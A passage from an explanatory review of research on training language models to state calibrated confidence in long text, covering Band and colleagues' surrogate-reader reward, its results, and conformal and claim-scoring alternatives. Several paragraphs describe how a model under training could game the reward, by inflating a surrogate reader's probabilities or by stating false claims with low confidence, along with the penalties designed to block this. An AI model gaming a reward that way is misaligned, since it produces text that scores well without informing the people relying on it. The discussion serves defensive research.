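The second stage does use the correct answers. The model writes a paragraph, a reader turns it into a forecast for the original trivia question, and the log score of that forecast becomes the reward. Training ran for 1,500 steps with batches of 512, so having people or a large commercial model read every paragraph would have been slow and expensive. Band and colleagues built a cheaper surrogate reader instead.

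The surrogate consists of two networks, because an answer can be any short piece of text and a single network couldn't easily output a probability for every possible answer. One network, with 3 billion parameters, lists the candidate answers it finds in the paragraph. The other, based on the fine-tuned Llama, gives each candidate a probability, and any answer not on the list gets zero. Both were trained on forecasts that Claude made on a separate set of 20,000 questions, where Claude was told to rely on the paragraph and ignore what it already knew.

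After training, the model's paragraph about the boy in the apple barrel gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*, so a reader who adopts these probabilities gets a log score of log 0.75 ≈ −0.29. The paragraph's claims about the plot affect the reward only if they change the reader's forecast about the title. If the model is also calibrated about the plot, that calibration must come from summary distillation or from generalizing what it learned about titles.

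Because the surrogate judges each candidate separately, its probabilities needn't add up to 1. With the log score alone, the model could do well by writing paragraphs that lead the surrogate to give several rival answers nearly 100% each. The reward therefore includes a penalty:

R = log f(x, z)_y − λ |1 − Σ f(x, z)_y′| + C,

where f is now the surrogate's forecast, the sum runs over all candidate answers y′, and both λ and C are 5. Suppose a paragraph raises the surrogate's probabilities from 60/30/10 to 90/45/15, which add up to 1.5. The log score rises by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 whichever answer is right, but the penalty is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. In general, multiplying all the probabilities by Z adds log Z to the score. This is never more than Z − 1, so any λ above 1 makes the inflation unprofitable. Band and colleagues proved that the reward is then strictly proper again.

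The surrogate is an imperfect copy of a real reader, and a model under training may find wording that earns a high reward without informing anyone. To limit this, Band and colleagues subtracted a second penalty,

β log [π_RL(z | q) / π_SFT(z | q)],

where the two π terms are the probabilities that the current model and the fine-tuned starting model would write the paragraph z, and β is 0.1. If the current model is ten times as likely to write it, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23. This keeps the text close to the kind that the surrogate learned to read. The constant C doesn't change which forecast is best, but they found that it reduced exploitation. Finally, they took the five saved versions of the model with the highest surrogate rewards, had Claude read their paragraphs on 1,000 other questions, and kept the version with the lowest expected calibration error.

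That last check also matters because the reward can favor overconfidence when a model can't name the alternatives. In practice, Band and colleagues treated any probability below 0.0001 for the right answer as 0.0001, so missing the answer entirely scores about −9.2. Suppose a model can think of only one candidate, which is right 60% of the time. If the surrogate gives that candidate 60% and finds no others, the expected reward, leaving out C, is

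0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 × (−9.2) − 5 × 0.4 ≈ −6.0.

If the paragraph expresses certainty, the first and last terms are zero and the expected reward is about −3.7. Filling the remaining 40% with wrong guesses gives −4.0, which is still worse. This doesn't contradict the proof of strict propriety, which compares forecasts over all possible answers, including ones this model can't name.

Scoring the stated confidence directly avoids this problem, though so far mainly for short answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give one answer and one confidence level. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence (its Brier score). A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

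The log score would be a poor choice in that design. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Band and colleagues' reward avoids this loophole because it always depends on the probability assigned to the right answer, whichever answer the model ranks highest.

Damani and colleagues achieved an expected calibration error of 0.03 on questions that required combining facts from several passages, compared with 0.37 when the model was rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On six other question sets, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) addresses questions with several possible answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning.

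## Linguistic calibration: test results and limits

Band and colleagues tested their training by having readers turn the model's paragraphs into forecasts for questions the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy is how often the reader's top answer was right, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from the probability the reader gave that answer. In most tests the reader was Claude 2, again instructed to ignore its own knowledge.

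The main comparison was with a "factuality" model, also trained from Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions. Its reward depended only on whether the paragraph gave the right answer, and its paragraphs included no statements of confidence. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE.

| Test | Factuality model | After summary distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
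| TriviaQA, Claude as reader (11,313 questions) | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| TriviaQA, human readers (1,008) | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy quiz questions (10,638) | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| SciQ science exam questions (13,679) | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| BioASQ biomedical questions (1,515) | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
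| Biographies of 500 people, scored claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The models were trained only on trivia, so the last three rows show how far the training carries over. It carried over only partly to the biomedical questions, where 39% of the model's top answers were right. Average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so if the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence on these questions was 0.389 + 0.342, or about 73%. That is much better than claiming certainty every time, but a doctor who trusted the 73% and acted on the answers would still be wrong more often than right.

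### How much comes from stating any confidence

Because the factuality model's paragraphs contain no confidence statements, Band and colleagues assigned each one a confidence of 100%. All the model's forecasts fall into one bin, so its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy (1 − 0.633 = 0.367). To reach an ECE of 0.108, the model would have to answer 89% of the questions correctly.

Treating flat statements as certain is reasonable, since people tend to read them that way. The paper supports this with a correlation of 0.993 between a fixed confidence of 1 and the human readings, but an ordinary correlation with a constant is undefined, so it's unclear what this number measures. The choice also means that a model can close much of the gap just by hedging. Without further training, Llama had an ECE of 0.257 on TriviaQA when shown eight example paragraphs with stated confidence, against 0.381 with eight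 ordinary examples, and its accuracy was about the same.

Summary distillation accounts for more than three-quarters of the difference between the factuality model and the final one. Reinforcement learning then cut the remaining calibration error (ECE) by about a third, from 0.166 to 0.108, and raised accuracy by almost four points. Comparing the models before and after reinforcement learning is the better test of the reward described earlier, because both state their confidence. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ECE figures are far apart with Claude as reader but overlap slightly with human readers (0.135 to 0.192 and 0.091 to 0.145), so the human evidence for this step is weaker.

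Asking GPT-4 to indicate its uncertainty barely changed its ECE on TriviaQA (0.212, against 0.220 without the request). Showing it eight example paragraphs that merged its own repeated answers, as in summary distillation, lowered the ECE to 0.119. That is statistically indistinguishable from the trained Llama's 0.108, though GPT-4 answered 80% of the questions correctly and Llama 65%. So a small model that knows less can be about as well calibrated as a large one, at least on familiar material. GPT-4 with the merged examples was better calibrated than Llama on the biomedical questions (0.281 against 0.342). On biographies, GPT-4 scored 0.210 when simply asked for its uncertainty, against 0.266 for Llama.

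Band and colleagues also tried skipping the training and having Claude merge eight Llama paragraphs for every test question. This scored 0.112 on TriviaQA (lower is better), which the trained model matched with a single paragraph and no second model. On the science questions, the trained model did better, scoring 0.213 against 0.295 for the merged paragraphs.

### Calibrated but uninformative

A model can achieve a low ECE without giving useful confidences, by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Band and colleagues checked for this with reliability diagrams, which plot the accuracy of each confidence bin against its average confidence. A model that gives every answer the same confidence would produce a single point. On TriviaQA, the trained model's points covered a wide range of confidence and stayed close to the diagonal, which indicates that its confidences were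 well calibrated and also separated strong answers from weak ones.

The diagrams don't give a single number for how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers rejected the log score for evaluation because it becomes infinite when a reader assigns zero probability to the right answer. The Brier score stays finite and would have measured both calibration and this separation, but the paper's result tables contain only accuracy and ECE.

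### Who the readers were

Claude 2 was used at nearly every stage of the training, from merging paragraphs to choosing the final version, and was also the reader in most tests. A model tuned this closely to one reader might do worse with others, which makes the test with people especially important.

For that test, Band and colleagues started with 117 crowdworkers. They kept the 32 who gave the expected response to a first example, and then the 15 who did best on an hour-long test of unambiguous cases. During the main task they dropped five of those 15 and deleted their labels, because these workers' agreement with Claude had fallen below 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All five had scored perfectly on the hour-long test, so carelessness is a plausible explanation. But removing people who disagree with Claude also makes the human results less independent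 of the simulated ones.

The remaining workers had an easier job than a real user. They saw the correct answer next to each paragraph, and reported how much confidence the paragraph expressed in its top answer and whether that answer was right. They had instructions to read literally, with examples that used numbers. Someone who doesn't know the answer, has opinions about the topic and reads quickly might infer a quite different probability. Even under these conditions, people's confidence readings for the final model had a correlation of only 0.63 with Claude's. On the 5% of examples that the researchers used to compare workers with each other, the correlation was 0.89.

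So the human test supports only the fairly narrow claim that careful people can recover calibrated probabilities from the text when they accept what it says. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements are percentages, which leave little to interpret, and suggest studying how people and models understand vaguer phrases. They also note that trivia and exam questions are a stand-in for the questions people face when making decisions. Their training method requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

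### Vaguer claims in the biographies

For the biographies, Claude split each text into claims, removed the subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also converted each claim's wording into a probability, using a list from a study of human readers where "likely" means 75% and "almost certain" means 95%.

The models that state confidence were more accurate here than the factuality model, even after summary distillation alone (44.5% against 39.9%). Band and colleagues attribute this surprising result to those models' less precise claims. Their sample biographies of the racing car designer Rory Byrne show the difference. The factuality model's biography includes a year of birth and dates for several career moves, many of them wrong. The final model's biography has no dates, and it gives 75% confidence to the claim that Byrne was a chief designer "for Formula 1 teams like Ferrari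 and McLaren".

A vague claim is easier to get right than a precise one and counts just as much in the accuracy score. The rise from 39.9% to 46.8% therefore doesn't show that the final model has more knowledge about people. Being vague when unsure can still be sensible, and other researchers have developed methods that make doubtful claims vaguer or, more drastically, delete them.

### Removing or blurring doubtful claims

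*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) deletes claims from a model's answer until the rest is likely to be entirely correct. GPT-4 writes an answer, splits it into claims, and then writes five more answers to the same question. The method scores each claim based on how many of the five additional answers support it, drops claims that score below a threshold, and merges the rest into a new answer.

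The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses checked examples to guarantee an error rate. For example, a user who wants at least 80% of answers to be free of errors could set the threshold using 50 checked answers.

1. For each checked answer, find the lowest threshold at and above which every surviving claim is true.
2. Sort these 50 thresholds and use the 41st smallest.
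3. If a new question comes from the same source as the checked ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among them. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or just over 80%.

The guarantee holds however poor the scores are, but the method has to delete more claims when they are poor. On biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's answers were free of errors, and the method raised that share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. The gain was about 15 percentage points both on questions people typed into Google, where the method deleted a quarter of the claims, and on mathematics problems, where it deleted a tenth. The researchers checked the answers by hand, which limited them to 50 per dataset.

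Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the guarantee is an average over questions, so accuracy for one topic or group of users can be much lower than the target. The guarantee can also fail if people start asking different kinds of questions. With calibration sets as small as theirs, the accuracy achieved varied between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

Deletion also discards information that calibrated text would keep. In Band and colleagues' example, a doctor could plan around a 60% chance of condition A, but after deletion the note might contain no diagnosis. In one biography of an athlete, the method deleted everything except a suggestion to use a search engine.

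In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) made doubtful claims less specific instead of removing them. They sampled 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added similar ones to form larger and larger sets, and GPT-4o wrote a claim to cover each set. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a single vaguer claim can cover neighboring years. They then used checked examples to determine how large the set must be to reach a chosen accuracy. On two datasets of factual questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range.

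Jiang, Liu and Van Durme object to stated confidence on the grounds that "likely" has no fixed meaning and "an 80% chance" might describe how sure the model is rather than how often it is right. They also argue that hedged text is hard to use in later tasks. A vaguer claim avoids these problems because it is either true or false.

Making an answer less specific can also make it useless. The trained rewriter changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to a claim about the year 1994 and then, when the required confidence was higher, to a claim that he wasn't born on a common birthdate. The paper reports that the method makes a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions, but the researchers had changed the grading to not penalize vague answers, so the comparison is little evidence of which model has more knowledge. A reader choosing between two treatments may find "A,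 with 60% confidence" more useful than a broad category that certainly includes the right diagnosis.

### Scoring each claim

All of these methods depend on telling doubtful claims from reliable ones. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024), Jiang, Ruan, Hashimoto and colleagues looked for a better way to score a claim's reliability than counting the sampled answers that support it.

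They built a network that links each sampled answer to every claim it supports. The number of links a claim has is the number of answers that support it. Their preferred score, closeness centrality, instead measures how short the paths are from a claim to everything else in the network. Suppose two of five answers support one claim, and two of the five support another. Both claims have two links, but the first gets a higher closeness score if its supporting answers also contain more of the other claims. False claims tended to be further from the rest of the network.

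The researchers measured how often a true claim scores higher than a false one, where 50% is chance. For GPT-4's biographies with ten samples, closeness scored 85.5% and counting 83.9%. Asking GPT-4 afterwards how confident it was in each claim scored 70.1%, and asking while it split the text into claims scored 54.0%. Averaged over models and datasets, closeness was 6.8% better than the baselines on a related measure of how well the scores identify false claims. Keeping only high-scoring claims made GPT-3.5's answers 2–4% more factual than the best earlier method did.

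The gain over counting is modest, and building the network takes extra computation. The method also assumes that each claim makes sense on its own. The more relevant result here is that GPT-4 did badly when asked directly for its confidence. Its repeated answers contained information about its reliability that its stated confidence didn't, which helps explain why Band and colleagues built their training examples from repeated answers. But closeness scores only rank claims. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right, so the scores still need calibration before a reader can use them as probabilities.

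In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead allowed a long answer to be partly correct, and compared a distribution of correctness scores with a distribution of confidence scores. They found that larger models weren't necessarily better calibrated, and that the results depended on which of their measures they used.

### Stated confidence since 2025

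Band and colleagues' reward depends on a single question per paragraph. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the confidence attached to every statement in a long answer. The model writes a confidence number after each statement, a fact-checking step judges whether the statement is true, and a logarithmic reward is highest when the confidence matches the verdict. With this reward alone, a model could score well by making false statements with very low confidence, but *LoVeC* also rewards informativeness and correct format.

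Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, found that even strong models often give varying answers to the same question without hedging, or with hedges that don't reflect the variation. They fine-tuned models on the models' own answers, with hedges added to match the variation. As with summary distillation, a mistake the model makes every time gets no hedge.

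Current models can still be badly overconfident about hard tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's forecasts of whether it could resolve open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results. Across 87 conjectures, all with forecasts of at least 50%, the average forecast was 62%, but the model solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since the model solved three of the eight conjectures with forecasts of 80–89% and only two of the 42 with forecasts of 50–59%.

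Results are better on easier material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two had better Brier scores than the human tester. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random guesser would. Models generally did better when they were larger or reasoned more, but newer models weren't always better.

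*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined how models from six labs searched for answers. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. That figure alone doesn't prove miscalibration, because a calibrated model that is 90% sure of everything makes all its mistakes at 90%. But GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence between 90 and 100 for nearly all its answers, which gives users little help in spotting the wrong ones. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more widely.

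In these three studies, models give one confidence number per answer or problem. The studies don't test whether a current model can attach the right confidence to each of a dozen claims in a report, the harder problem Band and colleagues set out to solve.

### How people read a model's confidence

Verbal confidence is also hard to interpret because models and people may use the same phrase differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability for each phrase in GPT-4o's answers to science questions. "I think" averages 0.71 and "almost certain" 0.68, while the human study that Band and colleagues used puts "almost certain" at 0.95. A person who applied the human meaning to GPT-4o's "almost certain" would be far too confident.

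Percentages avoid this mismatch, but people may not take them at face value. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites experiments in which users consistently overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and in which longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were right. This matters for calibrated paragraphs, which surround each probability with fluent detail. Band and colleagues couldn't test whether that detail would make an ordinary reader too confident, because their workers had the correct answer in front of them and were looking for a number.
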